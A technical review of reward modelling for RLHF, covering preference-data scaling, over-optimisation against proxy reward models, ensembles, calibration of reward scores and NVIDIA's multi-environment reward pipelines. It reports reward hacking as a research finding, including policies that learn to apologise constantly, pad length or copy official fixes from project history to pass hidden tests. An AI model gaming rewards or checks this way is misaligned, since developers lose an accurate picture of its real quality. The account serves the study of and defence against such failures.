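Hired labellers are too expensive for a clean study of scale, so *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, used votes on public forums instead. For each pair of answers to the same question, it treated the one with more net votes as preferred. In a trial with 800,000 pairs from each of three forums, StackExchange gave better results than Reddit or Quora on every benchmark. Pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board alone did nearly as well on general human preferences as pairs from the whole site.

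The main experiment trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million StackExchange pairs, using each pair once. The team then tracked the loss on 12 test sets, none of which came from StackExchange. The results depended heavily on what the test measured:

- On adversarial tests, in which the worse answer reads well but contains an error or misses the question, the loss fell as a power law for all three sizes.
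- On tests with objectively correct answers, size decided whether more data helped. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none of the six test sets. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones. Only the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all of them.
- On subjective tests, the loss soon stopped falling or began to rise. The 7- and 72-billion-parameter models did about equally well. This held for Chatbot Arena votes, expert annotations and GPT-4's labels.

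A developer who tested only small reward models could wrongly conclude that extra preference pairs don't help a reward model judge code or maths, when they do help at 72 billion parameters.

Style partly explains why results on the subjective tests stayed flat. Very early in training, the reward model was right on 82% of the pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. Nearly all later progress came from these shorter-answer pairs. The model therefore relied on length at first and gradually stopped, while some of the subjective tests continued to reward longer answers. After Wang and colleagues statistically removed the effects of length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on most subjective tests. More data still brought no improvement. The team has no firm explanation, but suspects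 that the preferences of forum voters and test labellers also differ in ways other than length and formatting.

Best-of-N results showed the same pattern. On Arena Hard, a chat benchmark that instructs its AI judge to value concise answers, the reward model's choices kept improving up to about 10 million pairs. On AlpacaEval, whose scores closely follow answer length unless corrected for it, the 72-billion-parameter model did best after only 0.6 million pairs.

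Training on forum data still helped as a first stage before training on ordinary preference data. The table shows the accuracy of 72-billion-parameter reward models with and without this stage, after correcting for style.

| Preference data for the final stage | Code, without → with | Arena votes, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 pairs | 60.8 → 69.3 | 64.8 → 66.7 |
| UltraFeedback, about 100,000 pairs | 67.3 → 70.2 | 65.1 → 66.9 |
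| RLHFlow, about 800,000 pairs | 72.2 → 73.5 | 68.1 → 68.9 |

On both measures, training on forum data and then on 7,000 pairs gave better results than training on 100,000 pairs alone. The benefit was much smaller with 800,000 pairs. A small laboratory with few labels therefore has the most to gain from the forum stage, provided someone else has paid for it. In Qwen's pipeline, which used GRPO, adding the forum stage raised internal evaluation results by 4% to 8%.

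### Over-optimisation against a gold reward model

Even an accurate reward model makes some errors, and reinforcement learning can make rare ones common. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Such a flaw hardly affects accuracy if few held-out answers contain apologies, but a policy trained against that reward model can end up apologising all the time.

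Using people to measure the damage from overoptimisation would take a huge number of labels, because they would have to judge the policy again at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. The team trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using PPO or best-of-N, and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's answers.

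One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With best-of-10, a 12-million-parameter proxy selected "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With best-of-100, it selected an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Scores on single prompts are erratic, and with best-of-30,000 the gold score for this prompt was back up to 0.55. Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose and then fell along a smooth curve.

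Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. The following formulas fitted the curves, with separate constants $a$ and $b$ for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

For best-of-N, the divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is about 1.8 at N = 16 and 10 at N = 60,000. The team chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results only up to N = 1,000, and the formula correctly predicted the curve up to N = 60,000. The RL formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't be right very close to that point.

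To find the peak of the RL curve, set its derivative, $a - b\log d - b$, to zero. This gives $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, and the gold reward there is $b\,d$. With the illustrative values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.3$, the peak is at $d = e^{2.33} \approx 10.3$:

| $d$ | KL divergence | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.6 |
| 7.3 | 53 | 2.9 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.0 |
| 28 | 786 | 0 |

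The curve is quite flat near its peak, so stopping at half the ideal divergence still gives about 95% of the best reward. But a run that continues long enough loses all its gains.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has half the variance of the gold scores. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for high noise, so each extra point of proxy score adds only two-thirds of a point of gold on average. The gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy may have learned from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

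With larger proxies, the gold reward began to fall at a higher divergence. In the RL experiments, a single value of $a$ fitted every proxy size, while $b$ shrank roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. In the example above, a small reduction in $b$, from 0.3 to 0.25, moves the peak from a divergence of 106 to about 400 and raises the gold reward there from 3.1 to 5.0.

More data also helped, though the trend was less smooth. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing. Adding new comparisons helped more than repeating old ones. Validation loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four, but 0.655 after one pass over 8,000. This is consistent with the benefit of a second pass on RewardBench 2, because those reward models were trained on much larger datasets.

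A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. Their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both. With only two policy sizes, this is weak evidence that larger policies are no more prone to over-optimisation. The 2026 creative-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues cast some doubt on it. With a reasoning judge of fixed size, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around training step 130, the 4-billion-parameter one around step 320, and the smaller ones near the end of the run. However, they measured this in steps instead of divergence, so the larger policies may simply have moved away from their starting point faster.

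PPO needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same proxy score, so a KL limit that is safe for one method can't be applied to the other.

### How far the curves hold

An experiment with a synthetic judge can't measure the gap between labels and what people actually want. If labellers mistake confident-sounding errors for good answers, a gold model trained on their choices will reward those errors, and the experiment will count them as quality. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. They also warn that reward models may resemble one another more than they resemble people, which would have made the proxies unrealistically good. Their labels also contained no noise, although people often disagree.

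*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found the same rise and fall under PPO with Meta's OPT models, using a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the finding to DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of the gold score. The RL formula fitted these methods' results with half the error of a quadratic curve in the divergence, and correcting for length did not remove the problem. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), calls the pattern "remarkably consistent" across methods and model sizes.

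The shape of the curve is therefore well supported, but the final judge in each of these experiments was still a model. Raychev and colleagues found that such a judge can miss repetition. In one setting, 94% of the stories the policy wrote at its highest-rated stage began with the same line. A person might like any one of these stories but would notice the repetition after reading ten.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked on the effect of data that Gao and colleagues had been unable to describe cleanly. Their theory treats the quality of answers as random draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $m$ draws is on average about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean, and $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ different answers. The data therefore can't identify anything better than the best of $2M$ draws.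 A limit $K$ on the KL divergence restricts the gain in a similar way, and together they give

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of answers in the data that are relevant to a given prompt. If $p$ is 1, then 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations and a million allow 5.4. The theory also implies that a developer should let the divergence grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A larger divergence invites over-optimisation and a smaller one wastes data.

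To test this, the team trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on $M$ comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they measured the highest gold reward that best-of-N reached with N up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this reward, compared with 80% for a line in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for a line in $M$. The trend held when realistic noise flipped a third of the labels.

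That is strong evidence for steeply diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for this formula. A line in plain $\log M$ explained 99.0% for the same proxy, which is statistically indistinguishable, although the square root did significantly better for the two larger proxies without noise. The experiment added data by adding prompts, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest, with 300 comparisons for each prompt. The curve may therefore reflect the variety of prompts as much as the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies and leave human preferences for future work.

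The creative-writing results on judge size agree with those of Gao and colleagues. With judges that answer immediately, a 4-billion-parameter policy's best Elo rating rose from 1488 with a 4-billion-parameter judge to 1549 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1719 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. The ratings are based on the 32-billion-parameter judge's choices. A reward model larger than the policy can therefore be worth the extra compute. Among reasoning judges, however, the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

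### Ensembles, early stopping and fresh answers

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answer. Separately trained models make somewhat different errors, so disagreement among them suggests that some of the scores are wrong. Suppose three reward models give one answer scores of 1.9, 1.8 and 0.2, and give another 1.1, 1.0 and 1.2. The first answer has the higher average (1.3 against 1.1), but worst-case scoring, which uses only the lowest score, picks the second (1.0 against 0.2). Uncertainty-weighted scoring takes the average and subtracts a penalty for disagreement.

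In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scoring both removed all visible over-optimisation from best-of-N. Plain averaging failed when 25% of the labels were wrong. Under PPO, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scoring reduced over-optimisation but also needed a small KL penalty to remove it. Many of the reward models had only 44 million parameters, although the results held for larger ones. A small laboratory could run the best-of-N test. Producing and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on NVIDIA A100 chips.

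Running an ensemble of large reward models during PPO takes a lot of memory. A single network with several scoring layers on top needs less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* reports that, in its OPT experiments, a model with three such layers reached about the same gold reward as three separate reward models. But neither an ensemble nor a panel of AI judges can correct an error that all its members share.

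Early stopping ends training near the peak of the gold curve, which can prevent a large loss in quality. In the creative-writing study, one 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at an Elo rating of 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the peak version would beat the final one about 85% of the time. Across the eight matched settings, policies lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training with reasoning judges, and 60 with immediate judges.

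The proxy score usually keeps rising after quality peaks, so the developer needs another measure of quality to know when to stop training, such as new human comparisons at regular intervals. A KL penalty is a partial substitute for these checks. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward at a given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as early stopping. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. Neither early stopping nor a KL penalty raises the peak, and too strong a penalty can keep a run well short of it. When Raychev and colleagues lowered the penalty coefficient in online DPO from 0.1 to 0.002, the policy's best rating rose from 357 to 1122.

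Retraining the reward model on fresh answers, as developers do when they collect data in rounds, can raise the peak. Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula that if $k$ rounds each cover an equal share of the distance $d$, and $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round, the final gold reward would increase by $b\,d\log k$. With the earlier values and $d = 10.3$, four rounds would raise it from 3.1 to about 7.4. They did not test this prediction, and they expected it to fail beyond some number of rounds.

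*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes such a test on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human feedback. Over-optimisation tended to decrease over successive rounds as the reward models came closer to the true preferences, but the gains shrank with each round. Policies that carried on from an earlier round often failed to recover if that round had over-optimised. Restarting from the original policy each round was more reliable but made optimisation somewhat less flexible.

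## Whether reward scores match human preference rates

Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher score, but training also uses the size of the gap between scores. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.8 predicts that people would choose the higher-scoring answer 69% of the time. Reward-score calibration is the agreement between such predictions and people's actual choices. It is separate from whether the trained model's confidence in its own answers is justified. The reward model is overconfident if people choose the higher-scoring answer in only 55% of pairs with that gap, and underconfident if they choose it in 80%. Either error can occur without affecting accuracy. Huang and colleagues' careful summarisation reproduction, for example, produced under-calibrated reward models.

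### What the Bradley-Terry loss leaves open

The reward model's training loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding a prompt-specific constant $c(x)$ to the scores doesn't change the loss. If two poems score 3 and 5, and two answers to a tax question score 3 and −1, then 3 is the score of both the worse poem and the better tax answer. In practice one network scores every prompt, so the constants aren't entirely arbitrary, but nothing in the loss makes them consistent across prompts.

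The gap between two answers' reward scores implies a probability $p$ that a person prefers the first. If a share $q$ of people prefer it, the expected loss is $-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p=q$. For $q=0.7$, the ideal gap is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. However, most training pairs have only one label, and the loss on such a pair keeps falling as the gap widens, even if three people in ten would have disagreed with the label. A large reward model that memorises its training pairs can therefore end up with gaps that are much too wide.

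### Calibration plots and expected calibration error

To make a calibration plot, a developer takes held-out pairs of answers with human labels and converts each score gap into the implied probability that labellers prefer the higher-scoring answer. The developer then groups the pairs into probability bands, such as 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7, and calculates how often labellers chose the higher-scoring answer in each band. The plot has predicted probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis, so a calibrated reward model's points lie on the diagonal. Bai and colleagues' 2022 paper on Anthropic's assistant puts the score gap itself on the horizontal axis, so calibrated points lie on the curve $1/(1+e^{-\text{gap}})$ instead.

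Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the plot to one number. It is the average distance between prediction and observation, weighted by the number of pairs $n_b$ in each band:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{observed}_b-\text{predicted}_b\big|.$$

Consider a test on 1,000 pairs that fall into two bands.

| Pairs | Predicted | Observed | Predicted after halving all gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
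| 600 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 400 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.072, and the second group contributes 0.06 of it. Halving every score gap corrects the second group's prediction exactly but moves the first group's from 0.60 to 0.55, further from the observed 0.58. The ECE still falls to 0.018. No single factor can correct both groups, because the first needs its gaps multiplied by about 0.8 and the second by 0.5.

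Platt scaling, a standard and slightly more flexible correction, replaces the implied probability with $\sigma(a\cdot\text{gap}+b)$ and fits $a$ and $b$ on labelled pairs. Setting $a=0.43$ and $b=0.15$ matches both groups in the table. But two answers with equal scores would each have a 54% chance of beating the other, which is impossible. With more than two bands, the fit would usually miss at least one.

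A worse problem arises when the same gap corresponds to different preference rates on different kinds of prompt. Suppose half of the 400 pairs are maths questions, where the higher-scoring answer wins 90% of the time, and half are poems, where it wins 60% of the time. These average to the observed 75%, so the corrected prediction has no calibration error across the band, but it is too low for the maths questions and too high for the poems. A formula that uses only the gap cannot fix this, because it gives both kinds of prompt the same prediction. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from weather forecasting. Forecasts of a 30% chance of rain can look right overall while it rains on 20% of such days under one weather pattern and 40% under another.

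### How well calibrated reward models are

A reward model can have good accuracy and poor calibration, or the reverse. Tripling every score leaves the ranking, and therefore the accuracy, unchanged, but it widens a gap of 0.8 to 2.4 and raises the implied probability from 0.69 to 0.92. A reward model that gave all four answers to a RewardBench 2 question the same score would assign each a 25% chance of being correct. Exactly one of the four is correct, so the model's ECE would be zero even though it couldn't distinguish the correct answer from the others.

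Thies and colleagues found that better-calibrated reward models usually had higher benchmark scores. They measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of the Bradley-Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, leaving out the Ties domain. They used the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two answers, to convert reward scores into each answer's probability of being the best. Scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0, for example, become 53%, 20%, 20% and 7%. Their printed formula divides the raw scores by their sum, which would fail for negative scores, so they presumably exponentiated them first. The link between calibration and benchmark score was strongest for safety and for keeping to the question, and weakest for maths and precise instructions. The team suggests that a reward model's confidence is a weaker guide to correctness in maths because one small slip makes an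 answer entirely wrong.

These labels record which answer the benchmark counts as correct, but RLHF requires an estimate of how many people would prefer that answer. The test also measures calibration on which of four answers is best. Thies and colleagues prove that, in general, calibration on which answer ranks first doesn't guarantee calibration on smaller comparisons such as pairs, or the reverse.

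WildReward is a reward model from Tsinghua University that learns from users' reactions instead of preference pairs. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort the reactions in 186,000 public chatbot exchanges into four levels, from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction. The reward model predicts the probability of exceeding each level, and its score is the expected level, between 1 and 4. After Platt scaling, its ECE on pairs from RM-Bench, another reward-model benchmark, was 2.8%, compared with 8.8% for ArmoRM, an older reward model. Half of the benchmark's pairs were used to fit $a$ and $b$, and the other half to measure the error. The result therefore shows that a simple correction works on data similar to the pairs used to fit it, but not how well calibrated the uncorrected scores are. The error is again measured against the benchmark's labels,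 not rates of human preference.

Two of the studies looked at whether a score means the same thing on different prompts. In *InfAlign* (2025), Balashankar, Sun and colleagues at Google trained a reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, drew 100 answers from the starting policy to each of ten prompts, and plotted every answer's score against its rank. On most prompts the points lay far from a common line, and the deviation differed from prompt to prompt. The same score can therefore mark an excellent answer to one prompt and an average answer to another. The team calls this miscalibration, but it isn't the kind that ECE measures. A reward model with perfect knowledge of human preferences could still be miscalibrated in the team's sense, because it would give 100 equally good answers the same score while their ranks would still run from first to last.

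Peng and colleagues tested comparisons across prompts on 948 exchanges that ended in clearly positive or negative feedback. They measured how often a well-received answer outscored a badly received answer to a different prompt. WildReward did much better than reward models trained on pairs, as one would expect from the free constant $c(x)$. But the test labels came from the same sorting process as WildReward's training labels, which favours WildReward.

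### Bias towards particular models' answers

Only one of these studies compares scores with how often people prefer an answer, and it does so for whole models instead of single pairs. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, used the ratings that Chatbot Arena calculates from visitors' votes. If two models have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, voters should prefer the first with probability

$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}}.$$

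Zhu and colleagues had five reward models score many language models' answers to the same 805 prompts. Average scores mostly rose with Arena ratings, but a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had gone through preference optimisation sometimes outscored much stronger models. They then compared the win rate against GPT-4o-mini implied by the scores with the win rate $P$ implied by the ratings, and divided the difference by the larger of $P$ and $1-P$. For instance, if the scores implied a win rate of 78% and the ratings gave 40%, the mismatch would be 0.63. The actual mismatch ranged from 0.16 to 0.64 across the five reward models.

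To correct this, the team added one constant to all of the overrated model's scores, chosen so that the average implied win rate matched the Arena's figure. They relabelled pairs from 20,000 prompts with the adjusted scores and trained the reward model further on them. The most biased reward model gained 5.2 points on RM-Bench's chat questions and 1.6 on average, while the least biased one lost 0.3 on average. Further training without the adjustment made little difference, so the extra data can't explain the gain.

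A single constant was again too crude. The mismatch was 0.32 on maths and reasoning prompts but 0.89 on factual questions, and using a separate constant for each of six prompt categories added another 0.9 points. The correction also overshot on style. Emojis had appeared 2.4 times as often in the preferred answers as in the rejected ones, but after the correction they appeared only 0.6 times as often. The adjustment had marked down everything the overrated model tended to write, good or bad, including emojis, on which voters had not expressed any view.

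None of these studies runs the most direct test, which is to ask many people about each pair and compare the share who chose each answer with the reward model's prediction. Halpern and colleagues (2025), whom Thies and colleagues mention, come closer by training groups of reward models to match the split among annotators.

These studies also don't show whether calibration improves with the size of the reward model. Peng and colleagues trained WildReward with 4 and 8 billion parameters but don't report calibration for each size. The models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard differ in training data and underlying language model as well as size. Some improvement with size is plausible, because more accurate models are usually better calibrated and larger ones are often more accurate. The falling loss of the 72-billion-parameter model in Wang and colleagues' forum experiments is consistent with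 this, but Bradley-Terry loss falls with better ranking as well as with better calibration. Testing this properly would require training several sizes on the same pairs and comparing their calibration on repeated human labels.

### When calibration matters for training

Calibration matters most when a developer adds rewards together. Suppose answer A should beat answer B by 0.8 on helpfulness and lose by 1.0 on safety, so the sum favours B by 0.2. If the helpfulness model is overconfident and doubles its gap to 1.6, the sum favours A by 0.6, although neither reward model has changed its ranking. Balashankar and colleagues note that a policy trained on a weighted sum often exploits whichever reward dominates.

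Calibration also matters for filtering. On RM-Bench, dropping the pairs that WildReward scored less than 0.2 apart left about half the pairs and raised accuracy to 87%, from 77% or 78% on all pairs. Wider gaps did mark safer predictions, but a developer who wants pairs that are 90% likely to be right also needs the probabilities to be accurate. In the worked example above, a filter set at 0.9 would keep 400 pairs, of which only 300 are right. The Skywork pipeline retrieved fewer similar pairs when the reward model's confidence was higher, so overconfidence would leave hard cases with too little data.

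The effect of the KL penalty also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. The formula for the ideal policy, which DPO also uses, divides every score by $\beta$, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. If a reward model is equally overconfident everywhere, a developer who tunes $\beta$ by trial and error will compensate without noticing. But if it is overconfident only on poems, any $\beta$ that suits everything else will let the policy move too far on poems. The prompt's constant $c(x)$ cancels in this formula, so it doesn't change the ideal policy, although PPO's value network has to learn to predict it. The constant does distort comparisons between prompts, such as when a developer discards every answer that scores below 2.

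### Using ranks or normalised scores instead

Several methods avoid the problem because they don't depend on the absolute size of the gaps between scores. Best-of-N needs only the order of the answers. GRPO normalises scores within each group of answers to a prompt, which removes that prompt's constant offset and scale. Balashankar and colleagues replace an answer's score with the share of 100 stored answers from the starting policy that it outscores, so an answer that outscores 83 of them gets 0.83. Any change to the reward model that preserves the order of its scores leaves this number the same. With 100 stored answers, the estimates for all answers to a prompt are simultaneously within 0.14 of the true shares with 95% probability.

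Ranks also give $\beta$ the same meaning on every prompt. In the team's idealised theory, the ideal policy at $\beta=0.1$ has a 90% win rate against the starting policy for each prompt, as scored by the reward model, at a KL divergence of 1.3. Using the rank as the reward gives the objective of IPO, a relative of DPO, while using its logarithm gives best-of-N distillation, which trains the policy to imitate its own best-of-N answers.

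With PPO, the rank reward gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than IPO and best-of-N distillation on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, and a similar one on summarisation. It roughly matched a simplified GRPO. The judge was a larger model that agreed with human labels on about 77% of pairs. Producing and scoring the stored answers took about 29% of total training time.

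The team also reports that calibrated reward models were less susceptible to a phrase planted in the preferred training answers. That finding is hard to reconcile with the method, which converts scores to ranks and so can't reverse the order of two answers to the same prompt.

If scores are well calibrated, a gap of 0.02 means that two answers are about equally good and the algorithm should barely change the policy. Ranks discard the size of the gap, so a new answer can get anything from 0 to 1 even if all 100 stored answers are nearly identical in quality. GRPO has the same weakness because it normalises scores within each group. Calibrated scores would therefore be better if a developer could get them, but ranks and normalised scores are safer when gaps are unreliable.

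### Why a correction can fail during training

A developer fits any of these corrections on a particular set of answers, but the policy then learns to write different ones. Suppose the reward is an answer's rank among the starting policy's answers. At $\beta=0.01$, the lowest value that Balashankar and colleagues tried, about 63% of the ideal policy's answers would fall in the top 1% of the starting policy's range. Comparing them with a hundred stored answers would barely separate them, and many would score exactly 1.0, so the reward would give little guidance just as the policy gets good. Drawing new answers from the current policy, as GRPO does at every step, avoids this but takes more compute during training.

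Platt scaling fails for a different reason. Before training, a gap of 2.2 may correctly mean that people prefer the higher-scoring answer 90% of the time. Suppose the reward model, like the one described earlier, overrates apologies by 2 points. As training makes apologies more common, they cause more of the large gaps, and people prefer the higher-scoring answer less often. Because $a$ and $b$ were fitted to the old answers, the stated probability is now too high. Refitting them on new answers would correct the probability, but with a positive $a$ the apologetic answer would still score higher unless the reward model itself changed.

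CHARM changes the reward model, and Zhu and colleagues found that its implied win rates moved closer to Arena ratings even for two language models not used in the correction. They then used the corrected reward model to label pairs for DPO. The 7-billion-parameter policy trained on those pairs scored 74.5 on the most lenient measure of an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 72.3 using the original reward model and 72.1 before training. These results are encouraging, but all the answers came from fixed models, so no policy had the chance to find new errors in the reward model during training. Developers who already collect human comparisons in rounds can use part of each new batch to redraw the calibration plot and check whether score gaps still predict people's choices.

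## Combining and serving several sources of reward

Large developers rarely score every answer with one reward model. A training batch may contain maths problems, coding tasks, requests for advice and attempts to extract dangerous instructions, and a scorer that suits one can be useless for another. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, lists 21 training environments (sets of tasks, each with its own way of scoring answers) and 37 datasets. NVIDIA trains on all of them at once because training on a single environment made the model much worse at other tasks.

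### One answer's path to a reward

The system first sends each answer to the verifier or reward model for its environment, a step that *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) calls routing. Many environments need only a program to check the answer. In one from *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the policy sends emails and schedules meetings in a simulated workplace, and a checker compares the resulting database with the correct one. In another environment, the policy must write a summary in a fixed data format. For simplicity, NVIDIA rewards any output that fits the format and ignores the content, so a summary with false statements can still earn the full reward.

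A policy can also pass a good check by cheating. In software tasks, the checker runs hidden tests on the policy's code, but the official fix may still be in the project's history, where the policy can copy it. While training *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA deleted all later changes from each copy of the project and blocked commands that could download them.

If the prompt asks for an explanation of opportunity cost for a teenager, no automatic check is available, so the system sends the answer to a generative reward model, a language model that writes an assessment before it gives scores. For Nemotron 3 Nano, the policy generates 16 answers to each prompt. Comparing every pair would take 120 comparisons, so NVIDIA arranges the answers in a ring and compares each one only with its two neighbours, which takes 16. Each answer appears once in first position and once in second, which reduces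 the effect of order.

In each comparison, the generative reward model gives both answers a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair on a six-point scale. An answer's base reward is the average of its two helpfulness scores. If two answers tie on helpfulness, the ranking separates their scores, and the resulting gap can be larger than one between untied scores. For example, if both answers score 4 and the ranking is 2 (where 1 means the first answer is far better), their scores become 5.5 and 2.5, a wider gap than between untied scores of 4 and 3.

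NVIDIA found that responses quickly grew longer with this reward alone. Most of the growth was in the policy's reasoning, which is not part of the generative reward model's input. NVIDIA therefore added a length term. The shortest reasoning in the group gets a weight of 1, the longest gets 0, and the rest fall in between. The system subtracts the group's average weight from each weight and adds half of the result to that response's reward. It does the same for the length of the final answer. The table shows how to calculate the reasoning term for an invented group of four answers.

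| Base reward | Reasoning tokens | Length term | Total reward | Advantage without → with length term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 200 | +0.22 | 3.72 | −1.5 → −1.5 |
| 4.0 | 400 | +0.09 | 4.09 | −0.3 → −0.1 |
| 4.5 | 600 | −0.03 | 4.47 | 0.9 → 1.3 |
| 4.5 | 1,000 | −0.28 | 4.22 | 0.9 → 0.3 |

The two best answers have the same base reward, but the longer one now gets about a quarter of the other's advantage. The shortest answer can also earn a bonus of 0.5 if its base reward is in roughly the top fifth of the group. NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy.

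For safety, NVIDIA added one environment that discourages needless refusals and another that trains Nemotron 3 Super to resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training). The generative reward model also follows written principles on safety and on how Nemotron should describe itself.

*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes a stricter rule for tasks that involve tools. The reward is normally the share $c$ of required criteria that the policy meets, minus a term for prohibited content. If the policy causes a side effect that nobody requested, the reward becomes $0.25c - 0.25$. A policy that meets every criterion but deletes an unrelated file therefore gets 0, the same as one that does no harm and meets no criteria. Under a fixed penalty of 0.3, the policy that deleted the file would get 0.7, more than the 0.5 for a policy that met half the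 criteria without side effects.

Normalisation then puts the rewards on a common scale. A pass/fail check gives 0 or 1, while helpfulness scores span four points. GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, so both produce advantages of similar size. Without that division, the helpfulness scores could have up to four times as much influence. Once the scales match, each environment's influence depends mainly on its share of the prompts. Nemotron 3 Super uses 256 prompts per step, or about 12 per environment if NVIDIA divided them equally. The Ultra team found that adding environments diluted the training signal for each one, so it trained more than ten specialist models and used them to teach the final model.

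NVIDIA's software logs each answer's tokens and the probabilities the policy gave them, because the update needs both. A developer should also log each part of the reward separately, because a rise in the total from 4.1 to 4.4 could come from clearer explanations or just from shorter ones.

A typical small replication, such as Huang and colleagues' summarisation project, lacks most of this. It has one learned scorer, one kind of task and a KL penalty, but no code sandbox, safety environment or large judge model. With only one reward, it can't reveal conflicts between rewards. It may also need safeguards that a large developer can drop. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA tested a KL penalty and a method of reshaping unbounded reward scores as ways to stabilise training. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without them and the results were similar or slightly better.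 The experiments with a 7-billion-parameter reward model used a different policy, so the larger reward model may not be the only reason training was stable.

### Generative reward models and rubrics

NVIDIA trains its generative reward model by reinforcement learning as well. The model's reward falls by the distance between each score it gives and the matching score in the preference data, and by 10 if it breaks the required format. Suppose two answers have helpfulness scores of 4 and 2 in the data, and a ranking score of 2. A model that writes 4, 3 and 3 gets a reward of −2, because its last two scores are each off by one. NVIDIA also shows the model every pair of answers in both orders so that it doesn't learn to favour an answer for its position.

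Writing text for every judgement takes much more compute than outputting a single score. Nemotron 3 Nano's preference training uses 128 prompts per step with 16 answers each, so even comparing each answer only with the next one in a ring requires 2,048 written comparisons per step, while comparing all pairs would require 15,360. If each ring comparison ran to 1,000 tokens, a model with 235 billion parameters would have to write about two million tokens before each policy update.

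NVIDIA has since reduced this overhead by penalising long reasoning when it trains the generative reward model. It also reused Ultra's generative reward model to train the smaller model described in *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026).

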